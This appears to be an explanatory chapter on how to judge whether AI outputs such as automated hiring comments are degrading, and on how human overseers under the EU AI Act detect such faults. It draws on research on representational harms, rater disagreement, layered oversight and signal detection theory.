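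Better accuracy would have helped in both welfare cases and at Google. It would not have helped the people in Grok's images, because the system was doing what users asked, and a more realistic picture would probably be worse for the person in it.

How quickly anyone noticed depended partly on who could see the fault. Alciné could see it on his phone, and the women in Grok's public replies could see what it had done to their photographs. Dutch parents could not see their risk scores. Robodebt recipients could see their own debts, but they might have blamed their own poor records, and they could not see the hundreds of thousands of other letters. Taylor and Palmen could better see what was happening across many cases, and both reported it, but their superiors carried on.

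## Who decides whether an output is degrading

Jacky Alciné could see for himself what was wrong with Google's label, and few people disputed his judgment. People disagree more about other outputs. Suppose the hiring company sends the bookkeeper the comment about her accent. She says it is probably fair, since employers have told her the same thing for years. A specialist in discrimination calls it demeaning. The company then asks 100 members of the public, and most see only a blunt remark. The company has another 999 comments to check, so it has to decide whose judgment counts.

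### Experts with a definition

An expert can judge comments that the applicants never see, can apply one definition to all of them, and may know the history that makes a harmless-looking word offensive. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) hold that representational harms affect the standing of a whole social group rather than particular people. If so, the bookkeeper cannot excuse the comment on behalf of everyone who speaks as she does.

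Katzman and colleagues study image tagging, in which software labels pictures so that people can search them or blind users can hear what they show. An earlier version of the work, from 2021, listed five types of harm.

| Type | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denying self-identification | Imposes an identity on people without their consent, or even their knowledge | Software tags someone as a man without asking |
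| Reifying groups | Presents social groups as natural and fixed | A tagger offers two genders and reads them from appearance |
| Stereotyping | Repeats oversimplified beliefs that keep a group in a lower position | Female doctors get the tag "nurse" |
| Erasing | Fails to recognise people, or things that matter to a group | People in hijabs do not get the tag "person" |
| Demeaning | Presents a group as lower in status and less deserving of respect | A religious group's wedding clothes get the tag "costume" |

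The 2023 version counts only the last four as representational harms. It treats denying self-identification as a harm to individuals that can lead to any of the others when it forms a pattern. The change is relevant to who should decide. A person knows better than any expert which gender or ethnicity she claims, so her word should be close to final on that point, but she has no such private knowledge of whether a sentence ranks her group below others.

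Even experts who share these definitions can disagree about what to do. The simplest way to stop a tagger from reifying groups is to delete every tag that names one, but doing so may erase those groups. Katzman and colleagues suggest that the right choice depends partly on the users. A social media company might delete the tags to avoid insults, while the developers of a tool for blind people might decide that leaving a group out is worse than an occasional wrong tag.

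### Turning definitions into counts

To apply a definition to thousands of outputs, researchers need something they can count. Katzman and colleagues sort the existing methods into five families, each of which could help to detect demeaning tags:

- *Incidence*: look for tags or pairings already known to be offensive, such as racial slurs.
- *Distribution*: compare how often different groups get a tag such as "beautiful".
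- *Performance*: compare how accurately the system applies the tag "human" to different groups.
- *Perturbation*: alter one detail, for instance by adding a Chinese dress to a picture, and see whether the tag "costume" appears.
- *Internals*: find out which part of a picture the system relied on, such as a dark-skinned person's face when it chose the tag "janitor".

All five families can also measure the other types of harm, so readers cannot tell from a figure alone which harm the researcher had in mind. The incidence method can only detect offensive pairings that somebody has already thought of. A check for slurs would have missed "gorilla" because it is an ordinary word.

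In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) developed ways to measure the five types in software that describes a picture in one sentence. They ran VinVL, then a leading captioning system, on 17,360 pictures from the COCO collection and 14,560 from the Conceptual Captions collection, and compared its captions with labels or captions that people had written.

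In one test for stereotyping, Wang and colleagues looked for caption words that the picture did not justify, on the theory that the system may have based them on a stereotype. They found at least one such word in 65% of the COCO captions and 79% of the others. They call these figures upper bounds because many of the flagged words were harmless. For example, their method relied on a database of English words that treats "street" as more specific than "road", so it could flag a caption for mentioning a street.

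The researchers also tested whether the system mentioned the same object equally often for different people, after adjusting for the object's size and position. The system was less likely to mention a tie when the person wearing it looked female. Of the 500 most common kinds of object, 23 showed a difference by gender and 20 by skin tone. With 500 comparisons at the usual 95% level, chance alone could produce about 25 differences, so these totals are weak evidence. The result for ties is more believable because it fits a familiar stereotype.

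Wang and colleagues measured demeaning captions in four ways:

- They searched for words on lists of insults and harsh judgements. They found none in the system's COCO captions and 28 in the others, though the second figure could be anything from 7 to 613 depending on which dictionary meanings count.
- They checked whether the system left people out of its descriptions. It omitted people with darker skin about 1.1 percentage points more often than people with lighter skin, but the margin of error was 1.6 points.
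- They looked for four insults that depend on context, such as calling Black men "boys" or women "girls". The system produced 27 in COCO and 45 in the other collection.
- They looked for "female" used as a noun for a woman. The system never did this in COCO, while people had done it 33 times.

People also used more context-dependent insults than the system did, with 178 in COCO. Wang and colleagues think the system uses fewer demeaning words because its captions are less varied than human ones. Each picture also has five human captions and only one from the system, which may account for much of the gap.

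Word lists can flag outputs that don't fit the definition behind the count and miss others that do. One caption counted as demeaning because it contained the word "clown", which would insult a judge but may simply describe a circus performer. The comment about the bookkeeper, "Heavy accent, probably not capable of complex work," would probably not be counted, since none of its words is an insult.

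The study could also miss some harms because both image collections may lack pictures of some situations, and the word database lacks terms such as "non-binary". To compare groups, the researchers used labels from annotators who had looked at each person and marked them as male or female and as darker- or lighter-skinned. They acknowledge that these labels may have misdescribed or erased people, which is among the harms they set out to measure. Their own method relied on experts, and they recommend that later work involve people whom captioning systems have harmed or could harm.

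### Raters and the vote they produce

Corvi and colleagues hold that an output's meaning depends on how a human reader interprets it. If they are right, the obvious way to find out what an output means is to ask many readers. The judgment of a panel of ordinary raters is harder to dismiss as one specialist's politics, and with enough raters, individual quirks tend to cancel out.

The result still depends on who the raters are. Suppose the company's 100 raters match its applicants, so that 80 are native speakers and 20 are not. Eight of the native speakers and 15 of the others call the comment degrading. A majority vote finds the comment not degrading, by 77 to 23, even though three quarters of the non-native speakers, who speak as the bookkeeper does, object to it. The company could count only the non-native speakers' votes, or give each group equal weight, but either way it would be deciding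 whose judgement matters before the vote.

In 2022 the computer scientist Maarten Sap and colleagues asked several hundred Americans to rate online posts for toxicity. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to find anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to find posts in African American English toxic. These differences do not look like random error that a bigger sample would remove.

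Developers increasingly use large language models in place of human raters, because a model can check thousands of outputs cheaply. Such a model can apply a fixed rule well. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour by AI systems, had six people each judge whether 30 responses broke a particular rule, and had a model judge the same responses. The model agreed with them in 86.7% of 180 comparisons. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was about as high as between the human raters. The result is good evidence that the model can follow the rule, but not that the rule is right, and six people are too few to represent the groups that might object to the rule.

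Agreement tends to be lower where the judgement depends more on culture. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with those of human annotators on a 5% sample of prompts and responses in South Asian languages. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.66 for offensive or hateful content, 0.61 for discrimination by gender and caste, and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. The drop is modest, but it affects the kinds of cases where a company would most want a second opinion.

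A model may also agree with a panel of raters as a whole but not with some groups within it. *AltRA-Test* (2026) examines whether a model can stand in for human annotators. One of its datasets, DICES-350, contains 350 chatbot conversations that more than a hundred Americans rated for safety. Four models passed when the test compared them with the whole pool of raters. When it compared them separately with each of 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed for every group. The other three failed for Latinx raters.

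*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with ten groups of content raters and found mismatches that persisted across models and tasks, although different models could most resemble different groups.

A developer might try to fix this by telling the model to judge as a member of a particular group would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that such instructions have little effect on average, because they bring the model's judgments closer to those of some groups and further from those of others, especially minorities. The company would do better to ask some of the 200 than to ask a model to answer as a non-native speaker.

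### Asking the people concerned

The bookkeeper knows things that an expert or a rater probably doesn't. She may recognise "not capable of complex work" as the phrase local agencies use before they offer people like her a cleaning job. She also has to live with the result. If other people decide whether the company has degraded her without asking her, they give her judgement too little weight, which is a large part of what was wrong with the comment. The Strasbourg court accepts a version of this argument: it holds that humiliation in the victim's own eyes may be enough to make treatment degrading.

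Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that researchers have mostly left this experience out. They surveyed definitions of representational harm and found that nearly all of them, except denial of self-identification, rely on something an observer can see, such as derogatory language or discrimination. They object that these definitions assume people exposed to a negative picture of a group will believe it, when they may well reject it. A link between a group and a bad trait may also be acceptable in some settings. If a model's output links less schooling to lower loan repayment, governments can use that information to help people with less schooling.

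Calling all of these definitions "behaviourist" is slightly unfair. Katzman and colleagues define a demeaning tag by what it implies about a group, which is neither behaviour nor experience. But Chien and Danks are right that a researcher can apply such a definition without finding out what anyone thought or felt.

They propose widening the definition to cover changes in people's thoughts and feelings that could lead to harm, and measuring those changes with questionnaires that psychologists have already tested. Suppose a lender's system labels someone a credit risk but the lender still approves the loan. The applicant has lost no money but may now think less of herself, and a questionnaire could detect that change.

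Chien and Danks's main example is a conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and it named only men. A girl who plays soccer might conclude that she has no future in the sport. They suggest measuring this effect with tools such as a four-item scale of perceived competence or a 23-item scale of feelings of inadequacy. They did not carry out these measurements, so the example does not show that the list discouraged anyone.

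Chien and Danks acknowledge that asking users about their feelings is difficult. Researchers would have to question users before and after a conversation, without knowing in advance what it would be about. Lasting effects might take years to appear and would be hard to trace to one chat. Constant surveys would annoy people, and those who answered might differ from those who did not. Chien and Danks therefore expect that researchers will often have to infer feelings from behaviour instead.

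A larger problem is that the questionnaires measure distress, which can have other causes. An applicant who is sure he is brilliant may feel crushed by a correct score of 30, while the bookkeeper, who is used to worse insults, may report no more distress after reading the comment than before. Under the widened definition, the correct score may cause a representational harm even if the comment does not. The proposal is therefore useful for finding out whom an output hurts, but it is a poor test of whether the output is degrading.

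### What students and workers report

Some universities use software to predict which students will fail or drop out, so that staff can help them. *Conceptualizing Algorithmic Stigmatization* (Andalibi, Pyle and colleagues, 2023) argues that these systems can stigmatise the students they are supposed to help. It uses a theory by the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan, in which stigma combines labelling, stereotyping, separation and loss of status, and depends on power.

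The case of one student illustrates the theory. Software counts her visits to the library and records that nobody in her family has been to university. It labels her "at risk", and staff take this as a fact about her rather than about the underfunded school she came from. An adviser then puts her in a remedial class or suggests an easier subject. She loses time, classmates and perhaps the career she wanted, although everyone involved may have meant well. Andalibi and colleagues assembled this account from earlier research and did not interview students who had received the label. It explains how a risk score could degrade someone, but it cannot show how often this happens.

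There is little direct testimony. *Lost in Translation* (2022) reports interviews with education experts, one of whom warned that many of these systems tend to "stigmatize students". Another thought it extremely unlikely that showing students their chances of failure would help them. The Hechinger Report describes students who fear that a prediction will reach their teachers before they can make their own impression, and that it will follow them after they have improved. According to The Markup's *The Dropout Risk System Is Facing Criticism After Our Report*, students in Wisconsin found their labels stigmatising, and the staff who saw the labels had not been properly trained to interpret them. These accounts show that the complaint is real, but they don't show how many students share it.

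Larger studies tend to record what students do. *Keeping an Eye on Students* evaluated a German university's warning emails to students whom a model had flagged as likely to drop out. On average, the emails had no significant effect. Some previously active students, mainly outside science and engineering, registered for up to two fewer exams and got slightly better grades. In programmes with a fixed structure, the probability of dropping out rose a little. A student who registers for fewer exams may feel that the university has given up on her, or she may be sensibly reducing her workload. The registration figures would be the same in both cases, which supports Chien and Danks's complaint about relying on behaviour.

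*AI decision making with dignity* reports an experiment on respect for workers. The researchers presented people with decisions in six areas of personnel management, including recruitment and promotion, and varied whether a human or an AI system made the decision and whether it was good or bad for the worker. Respondents generally reported more respectful treatment when a human decided, and also when the decision was favourable. On some measures they preferred a favourable decision by AI to an unfavourable one by a human.

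Susienka could cite the first of these results to support her view that people deserve a human judge. But people seem to feel more respected when they win, which makes it hard to treat such ratings as a test of dignity. Applicants would probably report excellent treatment even if a company invited them because its system had secretly rated them as timid. The respondents were also reacting to imagined decisions, which may not feel like real ones.

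### Outrage at people and at machines

People's anger at degrading treatment seems to depend partly on who carries it out, so feelings may not track degradation closely. In eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that participants were less outraged, and less likely to hold the company legally liable, when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. The blog post *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms* gives the total as more than 3,900 participants in Canada, Norway and the United States.

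Bigman and colleagues attribute the gap to people's assumption that a machine cannot have prejudiced motives. In line with this, participants were angrier at an algorithm when its programmers were men at a company known for sexism. In an experiment with more than 150 Norwegian technology workers, even those who claimed to know more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm.

The explanation may not hold everywhere. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who attributed more sexist motives to an algorithm than to a person for the same act. This was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than the published paper. It also concerns perceived motives rather than anger, so both sets of results could be correct. But if people do not reliably think of machines as free of prejudice, the lower outrage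 must be at least partly due to something else.

These participants were onlookers, and they were judging discrimination rather than insults. Their reactions still give a reason not to use public anger as the standard. When a company rejects a woman because of her sex, she loses the same job whether a manager or a program made the decision, and the company is responsible either way. If regulators acted only on outrage, a company could make action against it less likely by automating the decision.

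### When the applicant agrees with the insult

The bookkeeper's shrug is the hardest evidence to interpret. She may be resilient enough that the comment did not hurt her, in which case nobody should tell her that it did. Or she may have heard the same judgement so often that she now believes it. Hellman and Reinhardt both deny that a person's own feelings settle whether someone has demeaned her, and this case shows why. If acceptance made an output harmless, the groups that employers had insulted longest would have the least reason to complain.

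An expert who overrules her, however, risks assuming that anyone who disagrees with him must have internalised her oppression, and then no answer she gives could count against his view. A better approach is to ask for her reasons. She thinks the comment is fair because she believes that a heavy accent indicates limited ability, which her own years of keeping accounts show to be false. Someone can point this out to her without claiming to know her feelings better than she does. If she answers instead that "complex work" is the office's name for telephone sales, which she has never wanted to do, she has corrected the expert about what the words meant.

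Her acceptance also applies only to her. She can decide not to complain about the comment, but the company cannot use her decision to justify similar comments about the other 199.

The same kind of inquiry is needed when an applicant does feel degraded. The company then has good reason to look at the output again, and more reason if many applicants with the same accent react the same way. Since many white Southerners felt humiliated by integration, the number of people who feel degraded does not settle the matter, but the applicants' explanations may, if they can point to what the sentence implies and to how employers have used such sentences before.

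Applicants who never learn of a comment cannot say how they feel about it. If the company first admitted that it keeps such comments, it could show a sample, without names, to people who speak as those applicants do, and pay them for their time. Their answers would be evidence of how the comments read to someone with the relevant experience, but not of any effect on the applicants.

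## What overseers are expected to notice

After a company decides whose judgement counts, someone still has to find the degrading comments among the ordinary ones. This is the job of an *overseer*, a person an organisation assigns to monitor a system and intervene when its outputs are inadequate. In the hiring case, the obvious overseer is the manager, who has 1,000 scores and comments to review.

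### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, though for hiring the duty starts only in December 2027. The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops or markets the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 14, as the European Commission reproduces it with this summer's amendments, is mainly about the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The system has to reach the deployer in a form that enables overseers to:

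- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated results, a tendency known as *automation bias*;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide against using it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it so that it stops safely.

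Providers must enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives them some latitude. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though exceptions are possible for the police and border control. The Act does not require a second person to check the output of systems that assess job applicants.

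Article 26, also on the European Commission's site, sets out the deployer's duties. An employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants it is using the system. If the employer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

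Most of this concerns what overseers are able to do. Neither article requires the manager to find any particular share of the faults, and a manager who is aware of automation bias may still have it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* observes that current laws do not define adequate supervision or the competences overseers need. Regulators must still decide who complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist could confirm that the manager attended a course and has a button for rejecting scores. Finding out whether the manager catches bad scores would require a trial with scores already known to be bad. Only a trial could show that oversight is effective in the EDPS's sense, which requires a tangible improvement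 in outcomes.

### A right to dignity, but no test for degradation

Under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), explains in a non-binding guide that these rights are those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter's first article protects human dignity, so a degrading output can fall within an overseer's remit. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions degradation or describes how to recognise it. Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, calls for mechanisms to help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene", but it doesn't give criteria for that decision either.

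AESIA's guide leaves the question to risk management. The company is supposed to identify risks to fundamental rights in advance and address them in its procedures and training. If nobody thinks of insulting comments when identifying those risks, the manager will receive no instructions about them. One of the guide's examples, a system that grants welfare aid, suggests a standard of fairness. The officials who use it should be able to see how consistent its predictions are for families with similar characteristics. That would help them notice unequal treatment, but not comments that are equally contemptuous of all the families.

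The phrase "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" also poses a problem when degrading output is normal for the system. Suppose the vendor trained the comment field on managers' notes about earlier applicants, and many of those managers looked down on foreign accents. The system would then produce contemptuous comments at a steady rate from its first day, so an overseer looking for departures from normal behaviour would find none.

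The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price give a wider account of what humans in such positions are for. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025), a report by Dutch researchers, lists the eight roles they identify. Such a person may:

- correct errors and bias;
- limit the damage from bad outputs;
- give reasons for decisions;
- protect the dignity of the people affected, for example by making decisions more humane;
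- carry the legal or moral responsibility;
- signal that somebody has done some regulatory work;
- slow the system down usefully;
- keep a job that automation would otherwise have removed.

An employer that appoints the manager as overseer should specify which of these roles it means, because they can conflict. A manager who processes 1,000 applicants in two days can be responsible for all of them but will have little time to treat anyone humanely. A manager appointed to correct scores might also reasonably assume that someone else is responsible for the comments.

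Participants in the AlgoSoc workshop, who studied real systems in health care and welfare, also reported that the professionals checking these systems for unfairness had the same biased intuitions that had shaped the systems. The hiring manager could likewise find the comment about the bookkeeper's accent normal if it resembles what managers at the company usually write.

### Three layers of oversight

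One person cannot see every kind of fault, so Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. *Real-time* overseers check individual outputs as they arrive. *Systemic* overseers look at aggregate results over days or weeks, and can have the system retrained or redesigned. *Compliance* overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. At each layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene if necessary. They can pass problems they cannot solve to another layer.

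Gaube and colleagues turn this scheme into a template, which they fill in for the automated interviews on which the constructed case is based.

| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Transcription errors, audio quality, and accents or dialects that may upset the evaluation | Ignore the system and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Benchmarks and fairness measures, such as shifts in the ratings of subgroups | Warn the other layers, stop the evaluation module |
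| Compliance | Compliance officers | Problems that the other layers report | Decide whether a problem is one of fairness, warn the others, stop the module, suggest a remedy |

The manager has a tool that warns of poor audio and of a high *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. If an applicant says "I reconciled the accounts each month" and the transcript reads "I wrecked and sailed the accounts each month", one word is wrong and two are added, so the rate is three out of six, or 50%. Calculating the rate requires a correct transcript, which nobody has for a new interview, so in live use the tool would have to estimate it, perhaps from the software's confidence score for each word. That estimate could be too low for a speaker whose words the software gets wrong but scores with high confidence.

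The division of labour works well for transcription faults. The manager can spot one garbled interview, and the technician can discover that interviews with non-native speakers are garbled three times as often. But it puts the manager in an awkward position, because the manager both uses and oversees the system and, under the template, is also responsible for finishing the hiring quickly. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that faults may go unnoticed because there are many applicants and little time.

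Under the template, all overseers must also decide on interventions according to their training, duties and discretion. It sets no threshold, such as a word error rate above which the manager must listen to the recording. Discretion is useful in unusual cases, but two managers could treat the same score differently without breaking a rule. While filling in the template, Gaube and colleagues found that responsibility could become diffuse when two people formally share the role. In the AlgoSoc workshop, each group of participants tended to assume that the other groups knew more about the system and had more control over it. A manager and a technician could easily make the same assumption about each other.

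### What an overseer needs

People appointed to the three layers are not necessarily effective overseers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risks reliably.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the setting. A person working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the fault. An overseer has no causal power if the stop button does not work or if the organisation ignores overrides by default.

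*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response. Overseers do not need perfect knowledge, but according to Sterz and colleagues they may need to understand norms, society or culture to assess some risks. For example, a manager who has never heard employers use "heavy accent" as a polite way of saying "stupid" may read a degrading output about someone's accent as a note about audio quality.

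*Self-control* requires that overseers can choose a course of action and carry it out. Fatigue and boredom can prevent this. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is too dull for any normal person to concentrate on, the employer cannot fix the problem by telling people to concentrate. Someone reviewing their four-hundredth interview score of the day may have similar trouble.

*Fitting intentions* means the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A manager who shares the prejudice in the comments can have all the power and knowledge needed to act on them and still do nothing.

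Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Employers can therefore check an oversight arrangement by asking whether it would be fair to blame the overseer for a mistake. If the manager lacked the time or authority to correct the bookkeeper's score, blaming the manager would be unfair, and the oversight could not have worked. Sterz and colleagues' account is also clearer about intentions than the AI Act, which requires competence, training, authority and support but barely addresses whether overseers care about the people concerned.

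The account describes the overseer's position, whereas Gaube and colleagues assess effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their measure is easier to use when harm is what matters, since an employer can count the suitable applicants the manager rescued. It works less well for a degrading comment that leaves nobody worse off. If the manager deletes a jeering sentence that no one else would have read, the harm avoided may be close to zero, and on a strict reading the manager has achieved almost nothing. Under the expressive or the dignity standard, however, the manager may have done what an overseer should.

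### Detection, and the price of false alarms

These conditions enable an overseer to find faults. Langer and colleagues model how well someone finds them using *signal detection theory*, which psychologists also apply to hearing tests and medical diagnosis. The overseer looks at each output and sees some evidence of a fault, such as a nonsensical sentence in the transcript. Faulty outputs produce more of this evidence on average, but it is noisy, so a sound output can look suspicious. The overseer reports a fault when the evidence passes some threshold.

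An overseer's judgment of an output can have four results. Reporting a faulty output is a *hit*, and overlooking one is a *miss*. Reporting a sound output is a *false alarm*, and leaving it alone is a *correct rejection*. Langer and colleagues explain these results by two separate qualities of the overseer. *Sensitivity* is how well the overseer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and *response bias* is how readily the overseer reports a fault given the same evidence.

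Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 scores are badly wrong, as trained interviewers could confirm. The manager reports 80% of these and 10% of the 950 sound scores. That makes 40 correct reports and 95 false alarms, so most of the 135 reports are mistaken.

The usual measure of sensitivity, called *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from faulty outputs and the average evidence from sound ones. Its unit is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values are spread. If the evidence in both groups follows a bell curve of the same width, then

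*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For this manager, *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, so *d′* is about 2.12. Someone who was merely guessing would have a *d′* of 0.

A second manager who is equally sensitive but reluctant to challenge the system might report only 2% of the sound scores. Since *z*(0.02) is −2.05, a *d′* of 2.12 implies a hit rate of about 53%.

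| | Readier to report | More reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 50 | 40 | about 26 |
| Misses | 10 | about 24 |
| False alarms, out of 950 | 95 | 19 |
| Reports that are correct | 30% | 58% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.12 | 2.12 |

The reluctant manager's reports are nearly twice as likely to be correct, but they leave about 14 more applicants with a badly wrong score. Neither manager is better at telling badly wrong scores from the rest. If listening to a recording again takes ten minutes, checking the readier manager's reports takes 22.5 hours and checking the other's takes 7.5. The company would spend about an hour for each additional wrong score it corrected, which seems like little time when someone's job is at stake.

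A simple percentage of correct judgements would hide this. The readier manager, who caught 40 of the 50 errors, judges 895 of the 1,000 scores correctly, and the reluctant one 957. Someone who approved everything unread would get 950 right, and so would look better than the readier manager. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, warns that simple accuracy measures often mix up sensitivity and response bias.

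False alarms also become more of a burden when faults are rare. If only five scores were wrong, the manager who reports more readily would catch four of them and raise about 100 false alarms. After finding that 25 of every 26 reports lead to nothing, that manager may well stop reporting, even though the recordings provide as much evidence as before.

An employer that wants better results must know whether to change the overseer's sensitivity or threshold. Langer and colleagues divide the influences on both into task, system and person. In the hiring case, more time per applicant, a transcript beside the recording and practice with garbled interviews could all raise sensitivity. To catch 80% of the wrong scores with a false alarm rate of only 2%, the manager would need a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 2.9. Telling the manager to be more suspicious would mostly lower the threshold, which increases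 both hits and false alarms.

Gaube and colleagues use the same model to explain where monitoring fails. The information may not reach the overseer, or the overseer may fail to notice it or draw the wrong conclusion from it. They add that an overseer's interpretation depends partly on the perceived downsides of errors and interventions. A manager whom the company judges by speed has a reason to accept doubtful scores.

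The best threshold for suspecting a comment is probably lower than for suspecting a score. If the manager wrongly suspects a comment, the company loses one harmless sentence. That usually matters little, although the sentence might have contained something useful, such as a warning that the software had struggled with the applicant's accent.

### Why a hit needs a standard

The figures above can be calculated only if somebody knows which 50 scores are wrong. Trained interviewers can determine which scores are inaccurate, but Langer and colleagues point out that judging whether a score is unfair requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Until someone chooses one, there is no fact about whether the manager's report was a hit or a false alarm.

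The choice of standard affects who can detect a breach. If the standard is equal error rates, the manager could not detect one, because the manager sees one applicant at a time and the evidence would be in the technician's monthly figures. If the standard is individual fairness, the manager could recognise a breach by comparing two similar applicants.

The standard for degradation can change an overseer's results even when the overseer does nothing differently. Suppose the manager reads all 1,000 comments and reports 135 as degrading. The company first uses a narrow standard based on Corvi and colleagues' "demeaning" category, which covers only comments that put people down as members of a group. The company counts 50 such comments, and the manager reported 40 of them. The hit rate is 80%, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and *d′* is again 2.12.

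The company then decides that jeering at an individual is degrading too, even when it has nothing to do with a group. This adds 50 comments to the degrading category, including the one about the native speaker's squeaky voice. The manager had reported 15 of them. The hit rate falls to 55% (55 of 100), the false-alarm rate falls to 9% (80 of 900), and *d′* drops to about 1.47. The manager now looks much less perceptive, although the 135 reports are the same as before.

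Before counting hits for degradation, a company would therefore have to settle several questions. It must decide whether to judge a comment by its meaning or by the harm it does, though a manager usually cannot tell from the screen whether a comment has harmed anyone. It must also decide whether insults to individuals count, and whose reading goes into the answer key when a panel disagrees. If the meaning of "heavy accent" depends on local history, the instructions to overseers have to describe that history. If a comment can count even when nobody opens it, checking only the comments that managers open will miss some.

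The company could write a short definition and ask people who speak the way the affected applicants do to apply it to a few hundred comments, giving their reasons. If discussion could not resolve a disagreement about a comment, it would be more honest to leave that comment out of the test than to label it degrading or not degrading. Signal detection theory in this simple form allows only those two categories, so forcing a somewhat degrading comment into one of them would make *d′* seem more precise than it is.

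The company could use such a key to test its managers. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which a system is set to return faulty results so that the employer can see whether people rely on it too much. Planting an insult is harder than planting a plainly wrong insulin dose, because the company must first decide what counts as an insult. The planted comment should also be about an invented applicant, so that the test doesn't put a degrading sentence in a real person's file.

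A test standard is not correct just because managers can apply it. A company could raise its managers' hit rate by defining degradation as the use of a racial slur, since they would catch nearly every case. But passing over the bookkeeper's comment would then count as a correct rejection.

### Software that looks for unequal treatment

Software can raise an overseer's sensitivity by finding evidence that a person would miss. *Taming the AI Monster* (Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024) reviews a framework for monitoring individual fairness, intended to support human oversight. The manager sees one score of 38 and has nothing similar to compare it with, but software can produce the comparison.

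In the hiring case, the company would first set distances between applicants, which limit how far their scores may differ. A monitor of this kind might then take the bookkeeper's recording and make a variant with the same words in a native speaker's accent. If the company considers accent irrelevant to the job, the distance between the two versions is close to zero, say 0.05. The monitor runs both through the interview system. Suppose the original gets 38% and the variant 66%. The gap of 0.28 far exceeds the permitted 0.05, so the monitor alerts the manager and shows both results.

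The alert identifies a possible breach, but the manager still has to listen and decide, because the artificial voice may have changed something besides the accent, such as the length of the pauses. The absence of an alert is even less conclusive, since the monitor may not have tested the variant that would have revealed the problem. The monitor also has a form of response bias, because a company that finds the alerts tiresome can reduce them by permitting a larger gap, which lets more unequal scores pass.

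The alerts also depend on the company's choice of distance. If the company counts unaccented English as part of the job, the gap of 0.28 is permissible and the tool gives no alert. An overseer who relies on the tool adopts the company's view of what matters, possibly without knowing it.

Monitoring the comments would require a second distance measure, one that compares sentences. Suppose the variant with the native accent gets the comment "Clear speaker, suitable for complex work." The contrast with the bookkeeper's comment is striking, and it might lead a manager who had thought the original merely blunt to reconsider. Like the parity measures, though, the monitor would not detect mockery aimed equally at everyone.

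### The comment as each layer would see it

The system in Gaube and colleagues' template returns only a score, so the template doesn't cover the written comment in the constructed case. The overseers might still come across the comment.

Only the manager is certain to have the comment on screen, and only if they open the file of an applicant who scored 38. The warning tool may show a high word error rate, and the manager is instructed to watch for accents that could distort the evaluation. A conscientious manager would then ignore the score, listen to the recording and invite her. That would correct the inaccurate output and prevent the harm. But the manager could do all of this and still regard the comment as a helpful clue about why the transcript was bad, leaving it in her file for the next reader. A hurried manager might accept the comment as an explanation of the low score and not investigate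 further.

The technician works with totals, on a dashboard of benchmarks and fairness measures. The dashboard would probably show that the 200 non-native speakers get lower ratings, but it does not include the text of the comments. The technician could add a search for the word "accent". If the word appeared in 90 comments about the 200 and in none about the other 800, the technician would have found a pattern that a manager reading one file at a time could not see. The search would still miss a sentence such as "Copes so bravely with English." The training in benchmarks that the template gives technicians would not help them decide whether the 90 comments demean anyone or merely record a problem with the audio.

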